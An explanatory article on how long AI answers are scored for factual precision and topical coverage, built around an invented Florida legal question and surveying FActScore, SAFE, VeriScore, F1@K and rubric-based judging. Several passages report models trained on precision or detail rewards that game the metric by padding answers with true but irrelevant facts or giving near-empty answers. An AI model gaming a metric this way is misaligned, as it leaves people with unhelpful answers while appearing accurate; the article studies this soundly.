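# Accuracy versus completeness in long answers from frontier AI models

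## What accuracy and completeness mean in a long answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer professional questions in several paragraphs containing many separate statements. A long answer can fail because some of those statements are false, or because it leaves out something the reader needed. Researchers measure accuracy as factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct. They measure completeness as topical coverage, also called recall, the share of the needed facts that the answer contains. An answer can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

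### Two answers to one legal question

Suppose a Florida lawyer has filed a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, but missed the deadline for serving it (formally delivering it to the defendant). The lawyer asks a model what counts as good cause for late service. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) put nearly the same question to five models in a test of legal answers at the publisher Thomson Reuters.

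Rule 1.070(j) in the Florida Bar's *Florida Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025) gives the plaintiff 120 days from filing to serve the defendant. If the plaintiff shows good cause or excusable neglect for missing the deadline, the court must extend it. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Silvers* that without such a showing, the trial court can still extend the time, drop the defendant from the case, or dismiss the case without prejudice, which leaves the plaintiff free to sue again if the law still allows it.

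Appeal decisions show what counts as good cause. In *Roberts v. Stidham* (2009), the Florida District Court of Appeal found good cause where a process server had gone to the defendants' address at least ten times and finally served them 32 days late. The judges added that where the limitation period (the time allowed for suing) has run out, a court should lean towards an extension even without good cause. In *Capitalsource Int'l, LLC v. Pitsoulakis* (2019), the same court also found good cause where a lender had used private investigators, online searches and stakeouts to find a man it believed was evading service.

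Here are two answers to the lawyer's question. Both are invented for illustration, and no model wrote either of them. The short one runs:

> A plaintiff in Florida has 120 days from filing the complaint to serve the defendant. If the plaintiff shows good cause or excusable neglect for missing the deadline, the court must extend it. Repeated attempts to serve the defendant can amount to good cause.

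The long one runs:

> A plaintiff in Florida has 90 days from filing the complaint to serve the defendant. If the plaintiff shows good cause or excusable neglect for missing the deadline, the court must extend it. Repeated attempts at service can amount to good cause, and so can a documented search for a defendant who is avoiding service. The court may grant more time even without good cause, and it should lean towards doing so if the limitation period has run out. The plaintiff must ask for the extension before the deadline passes. Judges usually grant sixty days at first. If the court dismisses the case instead, the dismissal is without prejudice. The Florida Supreme Court amended other parts of the service rule in January 2026.

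A grader scores accuracy by splitting each answer into claims, which are single statements that someone could check. The short answer makes three claims, all correct, and the long answer makes ten, seven of them correct.

Two of the other three are false statements, or errors of commission. Ninety days is an easy mistake to make because it is the limit in the federal courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Amendment to Fed. R. Civ. P. 4(m)* (2015) records that this limit was reduced from 120 days in December 2015. The claim that the plaintiff must ask for more time before the deadline passes is close to an error the trial court made in *Roberts*. That court dismissed the case partly because the plaintiff had not moved for more time, and the appeal court reversed the decision.

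The remaining claim, that judges usually grant sixty days at first, is unsupported. The rule specifies only an appropriate period, and none of the decisions above confirms or contradicts the figure. The claim may well be true, but the usual practice is to count such a claim as not correct, since a reader who checked it would find nothing to rely on.

Checking completeness requires a different list, based on the question. The eight points below are a reasonable minimum for this lawyer, although another lawyer might merge two of them or add a ninth.

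| Point a complete answer needs | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Service is due within 120 days of filing | present | wrong |
| Good cause or excusable neglect obliges the court to extend | present | present |
| Repeated attempts at service can be good cause | present | present |
| A documented search for an evasive defendant can be good cause | missing | present |
| The court may extend even without good cause | missing | present |
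| An expired limitation period favours an extension | missing | present |
| A plaintiff who did not ask in time can still get an extension | missing | wrong |
| A dismissal is without prejudice | missing | present |
| **Points present** | **3 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Each gap marked "missing" is an omission, a needed fact that the answer leaves out. The two measures are then simple fractions:

*precision = correct claims ÷ all claims in the answer*

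*coverage = needed points present ÷ all needed points*

The short answer has a precision of 3/3 (100%) and a coverage of 3/8 (37.5%). The long answer has a precision of 7/10 (70%) and a coverage of 6/8 (75%).

Precision and coverage have different denominators. The denominator of precision is the number of claims the model wrote, while the denominator of coverage is set by the question and stays at eight however long the answer is. The last sentence of the long answer says that the Florida Supreme Court amended other parts of the rule in January 2026 and left subdivision (j) alone. The court's order, which FindLaw reproduces, confirms this, but the information doesn't help the lawyer. It raises precision from 6/9 to 7/10 and leaves coverage unchanged. A single error can also count against both measures, as the wrong deadline does here, because it is a false claim and takes the place of a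 needed point.

Neither answer is safe to act on. A lawyer with weak excuses for missing the limitation period could give up after reading the short answer, because it omits that the court may extend the time anyway. The short answer still has perfect precision, since precision doesn't measure omissions. A lawyer on day 100 could wrongly conclude from the long answer that the deadline had passed ten days earlier and that it was too late to ask for more time.

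### Reference answers, rubrics and judges

Counting by hand works for two answers but is too slow for larger tests. According to Yu and colleagues, a legal expert needs around 45 minutes to check one model response thoroughly. Larger tests therefore use materials that experts prepare once and software that compares the answers with them.

A reference answer is one that experts have written or approved, which a test compares with the model's answer. Yu and colleagues used reference answers that separate required information from helpful information, such as further court decisions. They compute coverage from the required part alone, so failing to cite an extra case does not lower a model's coverage score. They check the model's claims against both parts, and acknowledge that a true claim can still count against precision because the experts did not think to include it. If the eight points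 in the table were the whole reference answer, the sentence about the January 2026 amendment would be unsupported, and the long answer's precision would fall from 70% to 60%.

A rubric is a list of checks, drawn from the same expertise, that a good answer to one particular question should pass. The table above is a small rubric. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for each of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, with about 15 checks per question. Their scoring distinguishes checks that fail because the answer omits the content from checks that fail because the answer contradicts it. The short Florida answer fails five checks by omission, and the long one fails two by contradiction.

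Real models differ in the same way, though less sharply. Answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked the content for 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lacked the content for more checks (38.6%) but contradicted fewer (2.6%). For every model in the test, omission was much more common than contradiction. The contradiction rate does not fully measure precision, because a rubric has no check for false claims about matters it does not list.

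Most of these tests use an LLM judge, a language model that reads another model's answer and decides whether each claim is accurate or each needed point appears. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) had a judge label every claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by documents that a search had retrieved. "Not supported" was the most common label for every model on every set of questions. This result partly reflects the models and partly the search, since a judge can only confirm what the retrieved documents contain. A low precision figure can therefore mean that many claims are false or only that the search found too little evidence.

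Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that common precision measures give credit for any claim supported by evidence, even if it is irrelevant to the question. When they filtered out the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the training methods whose models gave long answers.

### Why short-answer tests cannot show the split

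Much of the testing of factual accuracy avoids long answers. *HoH* (2025), a test of how models cope with outdated information, explains that long responses are hard to assess. The best-known short-answer test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each question has "a single, indisputable answer", and a grader marks the model's response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of the set, cut to 1,000 questions. About three-quarters of its answers are a date, a person, a number or a place, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page.

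Each such question needs one fact and the answer contains one claim, so precision and coverage are both 1/1 if the claim is right and 0/1 if it is wrong. They can differ only when the model declines to answer. Coverage is then zero, and precision is undefined because there are no claims to divide by. Over a whole test, declined questions create a gap between the share of all questions a model gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. Amatya and colleagues report both. The gap is a useful measure of how readily a model guesses, but a model that rarely guesses may still omit a lot from its long answers.

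A more serious problem is that a short question already specifies which fact the answer should contain. "How many days does a plaintiff have to serve a complaint in Florida?" asks for a single number. The lawyer's question about good cause doesn't mention the limitation period, but a good answer has to cover it anyway. Choosing what to include in an answer is a large part of professional skill, and a test with one right answer per question doesn't measure it.

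Accuracy on short questions also doesn't reliably carry over to the facts in a long answer. The SimpleQA researchers left open whether it would, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this directly. They asked 16 models for five facts about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, first one at a time and then all five in one longer question. Almost every model was right more often when asked for each fact separately. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

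The experiment tested small open models, far weaker than the ones professionals now pay for, so the size of the drop may differ in stronger systems. The longer questions still asked for each of the five facts, so the experiment shows models failing to give facts they could otherwise produce. It could not test whether models recognize that a fact is needed when the question doesn't ask for it.

### Which models count as frontier models

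A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so the models that qualify change quickly. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a March 2026 test of mathematical proofs, chose its frontier models to represent the most capable at the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first. By November, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, was testing Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A company's flagship may not be its strongest model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) warns that the Claude Opus 5 it tested ranked below Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which makes a comparison with another company's top model uneven.

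A model's precision-recall profile shows its precision alongside its coverage. Most published profiles for long answers describe models at least one generation older than those on sale in December 2026. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 3.1. Even Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study includes nothing newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Research lags partly because it requires expert work, and a single legal question with its reference answer can take up to an hour to prepare or evaluate. A published profile is therefore evidence about the versions tested, but only a starting guess about their successors.

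That leaves three questions for people who have to rely on long answers: what a single quality score fails to show about precision and coverage, how models compare when the two are reported separately, and how to choose a model for work in which a false statement and an omission may do very different amounts of harm.

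## Factual precision: how many of the claims are right

The long Florida answer has a precision of 70% because seven of its ten claims are correct. Scoring it this way requires deciding what counts as one claim, where to look for evidence, and how to treat a claim that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. Software now makes most of these decisions, and different choices can give the same answer very different scores.

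### From an answer to a percentage

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. One sentence of the long Florida answer tells the lawyer that the court may grant more time without good cause, and that it should lean towards doing so if the limitation period has run out. Those are two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "It should lean towards doing so" means nothing alone, so the software rewrites it: "A Florida court should lean towards extending the time for service if the limitation period has run out."
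3. Find evidence. The software sends the claim to a search engine, or looks it up in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and keeps the best-matching passages.
4. Label the claim. An LLM judge reads it beside the passages and marks it supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Take the supported share as the answer's precision, and average it over all the answers in the test.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

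In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that later studies followed. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check each atomic fact, a short sentence with one piece of information, against Wikipedia. They didn't check whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported material. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

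FActScore states that its method assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia nearly meet these conditions, but legal questions often don't, since courts disagree and a wrong deadline does more harm than a wrong case date.

In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies. It uses Google Search instead of a fixed source, which keeps the evidence current (*HalluLens*, 2025). It also added a step to rewrite vague references and another to discard claims not worth checking.

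Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VeriScore* that both systems extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so a single true sentence can count four times: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning events or states that a reliable source could confirm, and it reads the neighbouring sentences so that each claim is self-contained when extracted. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

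VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5 as the judge, and Amatya and colleagues used it to compare training methods. VeriScore's headline number combines precision with credit for containing more supported claims.

Newer checkers are mostly designed to save time or avoid errors from splitting sentences into claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that splitting can change a claim's meaning or remove context, so their system checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, runs searches for only some of them, and stores the evidence for reuse.

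AI companies also run their own factuality tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the o3 model listed the claims relevant to the question, then browsed the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often a response contains any error, using conversations that users had flagged as wrong. This is a useful test of hard cases, but it doesn't measure the share of claims that are correct.

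### High scores for unhelpful answers

An answer with only one safe sentence about the 120-day deadline would score 100%, as the short Florida answer does. Min and colleagues recognized this problem from the start, giving the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

A model can score well on precision by making very few claims. Amatya and colleagues tested a model whose training had cut its biographies from an average of 274 words to about three. It gave 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the original model, but still had the highest precision of the six models tested (37.4%, against 35.1% for the original). On general factual requests, many of its answers contained no checkable claim. Its precision on those requests was 10.1% if such answers were counted as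 zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

Padding can also raise precision. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, another model in the same study said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. More than 93% of the claims in that answer had support, including the claim that garden designers consider the climate. For each model that answered at length, 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered those models' precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests.

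In the original human version of FActScore, annotators could label facts irrelevant, and those facts counted toward the total but not as supported. This lowered the score of PerplexityAI the most, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Excluding the irrelevant facts would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%. The automatic version has no label for irrelevance, so an off-topic fact earns credit whenever Wikipedia supports it.

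### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Most scores treat an unsupported claim the same as a false one. Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims against search results. The annotators found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 2.8% contradicted. VeriScore's method would count 144 of these claims as unsupported, but the evidence contradicted only nine of them. A typical inconclusive claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the two together, and a longer search by the researchers found no evidence for or against it.

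Some unsupported claims are false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For seven more, the relevant page omitted something it should have included if true, such as a leading film role. An unsupported claim is more likely to be false when the source covers the subject thoroughly.

Judges also miss supporting evidence they have been given. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Its precision figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

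When claims are checked against a reference answer, any correct point that the experts left out counts as an error. Suppose the writer of the reference answer for the Florida question had read only the text of the rule and *Thomas v. Silvers*, and not the two appeal decisions. Four of the long answer's correct claims would then count as errors: the three about repeated attempts, documented searches and expired limitation periods, which rest on those decisions, and the one about the January 2026 amendment, which rests on the court's order. The long answer's precision would fall from 70% to 30%. The short answer's would fall from 100% to 67%, because only one of its claims rests on those decisions. An incomplete reference answer tends to lower scores most for models that give correct points its author left out. This is a reason for caution with any legal test built this way, including that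 of Yu and colleagues.

### How far the evidence and the judge move the score

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, appears in two of these studies. Its biographies have four different precision figures.

| How the researchers checked the biographies | Precision |
|---|---|
| Web search (Amatya and colleagues) | 35.1% |
| Web search, after filtering out irrelevant claims (Amatya and colleagues) | 28.3% |
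| The person's Wikipedia article (Amatya and colleagues) | 14.0% |
| Passages retrieved from Wikipedia (Jafari and colleagues) | 8.0% |

The last figure comes from a different set of people and a different judge, so it is only loosely comparable. The first and third use the same claims and the same judge and differ only in the evidence. Wikipedia supported two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two retrained versions of the model scored below the original when checked against web evidence, but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

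*FactAlign* (2024) seems to point the other way. It replaced Google Search with a Wikipedia search tool in SAFE and found very little effect on the outcome, based on correlations of 0.93 between the two versions' counts of supported claims and 0.82 between their counts of unsupported claims. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large difference in the counts themselves, since halving every count from one version would leave the correlation unchanged. *FactAlign* also searched all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues used one article per person. The choice of source probably matters most for people with little coverage on Wikipedia.

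The choice of judge can change the score just as much. Human annotators gave InstructGPT's biographies 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT gave them 47.6% and a small Llama model gave them 56.6%. Without the passages, ChatGPT gave them 82.1% and gave its own biographies 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators.

Those judges date from 2023. Today's are much better, but the models they test have improved too. If a model gets 97% of its claims right, a judge that wrongly rejects 3% of correct claims roughly doubles the model's apparent error rate. OpenAI found that its grader for everyday ChatGPT conversations agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. The company inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Human labels are an uncertain standard too, since the two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed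 on only 78% of claims.

Wrongly approved claims are harder to notice than wrongly rejected ones, because a checker that approves everything will look accurate when most claims are true. *EAVer* therefore reports a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a checker approves.

Even splitting an answer into claims adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them.

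### Repairs and what they cost

A relevance filter removes padding, but it can also remove useful claims. In the human audit, Amatya and colleagues' filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore an upper limit on the effect of padding. Song and colleagues had already found that SAFE's relevance check discarded claims worth verifying. They also estimated that its rewriting and relevance prompts cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, excluding the text being checked. On professional questions, a crude filter might remove the claim that matters most, such as one about the limitation period that the lawyer never mentioned.

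Reporting contradictions separately shows how much of a low score comes from claims that the evidence contradicts. Jafari and colleagues do this, and their contradiction rates were consistently highest for biographies. However, a separate label for contradictions makes the judge's task harder. Song and colleagues found that models judged less accurately with three labels than with two, and merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims. Wang and colleagues give their checker three labels but also merge those two categories for their main results.

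*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a claim it labels "undecidable" as half an error. Its system refines its search over up to five rounds before deciding, which takes extra time and money. Its verdicts matched human judgments better than those of the earlier methods tested. The half weight is a judgment call, and it lowers the scores of models that make many vague or subjective claims, as the largest Llama 3.1 model did in the tests.

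The obvious way to fix reference answers is to list more accepted authorities. Adding the two appeal decisions to the narrow Florida reference answer would raise the long answer's precision from 30% back to 60%, and also adding the January 2026 order would raise it to 70%. However, someone with legal training has to find and read each authority. Letting the judge search for authorities that the experts missed would take less expert work, but it would bring back the uncertainties of web evidence, including sources that contradict one another.

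Of the three, I expect separate contradiction rates to be the most useful to a professional reader for the least money, since they need no new expert work.

### Reading a precision figure

A precision figure depends on the answers being checked, the source of evidence and the judge. Two models' figures can be compared if the questions, evidence and judge were the same for both and the gap is larger than the noise. Comparing figures from different tests is much riskier. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies in 2023. By 2025, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, about 1% of the claims that gpt-5-thinking made on FActScore's biography questions were wrong. The newer model is clearly far more accurate, but part of the difference comes from the method, because the 2025 grader could search the whole web and skipped irrelevant claims.

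Readers need to know how factual precision was measured, but companies don't always publish enough detail. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise an OpenAI system card for giving "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Average precision also doesn't show how reliable a particular claim is. ChatGPT's precision in the 2023 test fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. High precision doesn't guarantee that a whole answer is correct either. If 95% of claims are right and the errors fall at random, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of having no errors, and one with thirty claims has a 21% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so the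 actual chances are higher, but a long answer still needs checking.

Precision gives every claim the same weight. Correcting the wrong deadline in the long Florida answer would raise its precision from 70% to 80%. Deleting the harmless remark about sixty-day extensions instead would raise it to 78%, even though the lawyer would still have the wrong deadline.

Finally, the figure doesn't measure how much correct information an answer contains. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% with GPT-4o to 9.6% with the newer gpt-5-main, but the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. Testing whether readers needed the missing information requires a list, based on the question, of what a good answer should contain.

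## Topical coverage: how much of what was needed is there

Coverage is easy to calculate from a list of the points an answer needs, but most questions have no such list. Even the eight points in the Florida table are debatable, and a longer or shorter list would change both answers' scores. Measuring coverage therefore requires deciding which points to count, and methods differ mainly in who decides and how much work it takes.

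### A target number of facts

The cheapest method needs no list of points at all. SAFE came with a measure named F1@K, which VeriScore later adopted. K stands for the number of correct claims that a reader supposedly wants. If S is the number of supported claims in the answer, then

*recall = min(1, S ÷ K)*

Recall rises in proportion to S and stops at 100% once S reaches K. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and the answer's precision, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

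*F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for using a number instead of a complete set of expected facts, which is that nobody can feasibly define that set for open-ended writing.

With K set at 20, the two Florida answers and two further invented ones score as follows.

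| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 | Needed points present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 of 3 | 100% | 15% | 26% | 3 of 8 |
| Long answer | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% | 47% | 6 of 8 |
| The eight needed points and nothing else | 8 of 8 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 8 of 8 |
| Short answer plus 17 true statements about the history of Florida's courts | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 of 8 |

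The third answer gives the lawyer everything on the list but scores 57%, while the fourth has the same five gaps as the short answer and scores 100%. The formula doesn't account for what a claim is about, so claims about court history count toward the quota as much as claims about useful law.

Training can push a model to give correct facts that don't address the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment at Meta in which researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered no details of his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

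The researchers then measured the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards. When the reward depended on precision alone, average precision over six tests rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Adding a reward for detail raised these figures to 74.5% and 38.3. Both components of F1@K had improved, but GPT-4o preferred this model's answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that the model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. When they replaced the reward for detail with one for overall quality and relevance, GPT-4o's preference rate rose to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer.

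Another problem is that papers set K differently. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims in the tested models' own answers, which was 11 for everyday chatbot conversations, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead. *FactAlign* set K to 100 and treated an answer as a good training example if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75, so even an error-free answer needed more than 60 claims to qualify.

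When K is a median taken from the models' own answers, the models set the standard for their own completeness. If wordier models joined the test and K rose from 20 to 30, the recall of the long Florida answer would fall from 35% to 23%, even though the answer was unchanged. If every model left out the limitation period, the omission would not show up in K. In Song and colleagues' version, an answer of median length makes K claims, so its recall and precision are both S ÷ K, and recall adds no information beyond precision for a typical answer.

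Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers and penalises short ones that keep to the point. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while an earlier version averaged 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the lower score to the shorter answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the plain number of supported claims. That avoids a false impression of completeness, but it doesn't measure how much of the needed information an answer covers.

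K works well when the task supplies the list of claims to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) covers tasks whose prompts contain every claim the text should include. K is then the number of those claims, and recall depends on how many of them the text contains.

### Facts drawn from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues replace the target number with an actual list of facts, which software draws up separately for each question.

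1. A search retrieves documents that match the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. A language model breaks the documents into short factual statements, and the software merges near-duplicates.
3. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. The software ranks the facts by importance and keeps either a fixed number or all those above a threshold.
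5. A judge decides whether the answer's claims state or clearly imply each fact on the list.

Plain recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers. The weighted version uses the two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

*importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4*

*weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all listed facts*

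The constants α and β weight the two ratings. Jafari and colleagues recommend the combined setting, with both at 1, which gives importance a range of 0 to 2. Four facts about the Florida question might score as follows, using invented ratings.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause obliges the court to extend | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The court may extend even without good cause | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
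| A dismissal is without prejudice | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Florida amended other parts of the rule in January 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer with the first two facts and an answer with the first and last both have a plain recall of 50%, but their weighted recalls are 75% and 45%, respectively.

Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models on 183 requests for biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection of instructions that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. The lists averaged 11.4, 7.4 and 10.2 facts respectively. To see whether longer answers covered more, they also divided the average number of claims per answer by the average number of listed facts, which gave a claim-to-fact ratio. These are the LongFact results, with all facts weighted equally.

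| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per listed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. GPT-4o-mini came within two points of that recall with about 38 claims, and had the highest precision. (This precision ranking follows the paper's tables, which give GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 36.8%. The paper's text gives it the lowest precision and an F1 of 44.4%.) Qwen2.5-7B made slightly more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was eight points lower. Jafari and colleagues conclude that long answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality, and these results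 support that conclusion.

They also found that models cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list. This is reassuring only if the judge rates importance correctly. A judge might well rate the limitation period as having low relevance because the Florida lawyer never mentioned it.

The recall levels, 3% to 11% on biographies and 4% to 9% on LongForm, are harder to interpret. They may be low largely because of how the software builds its lists. The instructions for extracting facts tell the model to pick new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements, which could favour curiosities over basics. The two importance ratings also overlap more than their definitions suggest, since the judge's instructions describe salience as importance "for answering the query".

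The judge compares the listed facts with claims extracted by VeriScore's method, which ignores advice because it can't be verified as fact. This is a problem for professional answers, where a recommendation to file a motion at once could be left out of the comparison.

The main objection is that the list can only contain what the search found. Suppose the search for the Florida question returned the text of the rule and *Thomas v. Silvers* but neither of the two appeal decisions. Four of the eight points, including the limitation period, would drop off the list. The short answer's coverage would rise from 37.5% to 50%, while the long answer's would stay at 75%. Missing evidence, which tends to make precision look too low, can therefore make coverage look too high, because an answer isn't penalized for omitting a point that the search also missed.

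Even with a good list of required facts, it is hard to decide whether an answer contains each one. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about influential European film directors. A search for matching words misses Federico Fellini when the answer calls him "Il Maestro", and wrongly credits the answer with Jean-Luc Godard, whom it names only as an influence on someone else. The LongRecall system splits the answer into self-contained facts. For each fact on the reference list, it selects facts from the answer with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them implies the listed fact. If none does, it tries again with facts of similar meaning. The language model can also combine several statements, since an answer may spread one fact over two sentences.

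### Structured rubrics

A list of required facts works poorly for some questions. Someone who asks which dishes use an ingredient wants several examples, but no particular one. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues designed GAMUT, Meta's test with questions about photographs, to allow for this. Each of its rubrics has a structured version, which describes a good answer, and a flat version, which the judge uses to mark answers.

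The structured version sorts the content of a good answer into five types:

- a simple fact, such as a specific date
- a strict list, in which every item is required, such as the core ingredients of a dish
- a flexible list, a pool of acceptable options from which the answer needs some minimum number
- a process, whose steps must come in the right order and may include optional ones
- a relationship, such as how one option compares with another

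Each item also has an importance tier. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items improve it, and Context items are helpful background. Flexible lists occur in 86% of the questions, strict lists in 49%, and processes in 17%.

Fixed rules then convert the structure into yes/no checks, because LLM judges mark narrow checks more consistently than whole structures. Each item on a strict list and each step of a process gets its own check. Another check fails only if the required steps that appear are in the wrong order, so missing steps don't affect it.

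An Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one Answer-Critical check ("mention at least 2 of the following", with all seven named) and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer that names two of the dishes passes the critical check and two Valuable checks, and each additional dish from the list passes one more Valuable check. Dishes outside the seven don't affect the result, whether they are invented or are correct dishes that the list's writers missed. When a list has more than seven items, a few higher thresholds replace the individual checks.

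The Florida table counts repeated attempts at service and a documented search as two required points, but a lawyer might reasonably treat them as examples of good cause. Under these rules, a single check for at least one example would replace them, reducing the total from eight points to seven. The short answer's coverage would rise from 37.5% to 43%, and the long answer's would fall from 75% to 71%.

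To score an answer, the judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. Each tier then gets a score between −1 and 1:

*tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)*

*GAMUT score = 0.6 × Answer-Critical + 0.3 × Valuable + 0.1 × Context*

If a rubric has no checks in one tier, the other tiers share its weight. Suppose the seven dishes were the whole rubric. An answer with two dishes would score 1 in the Answer-Critical tier and 2/7 in the Valuable tier, for a total of 0.76 if the two tiers share the Context weight in proportion. An answer with five dishes would score 0.90.

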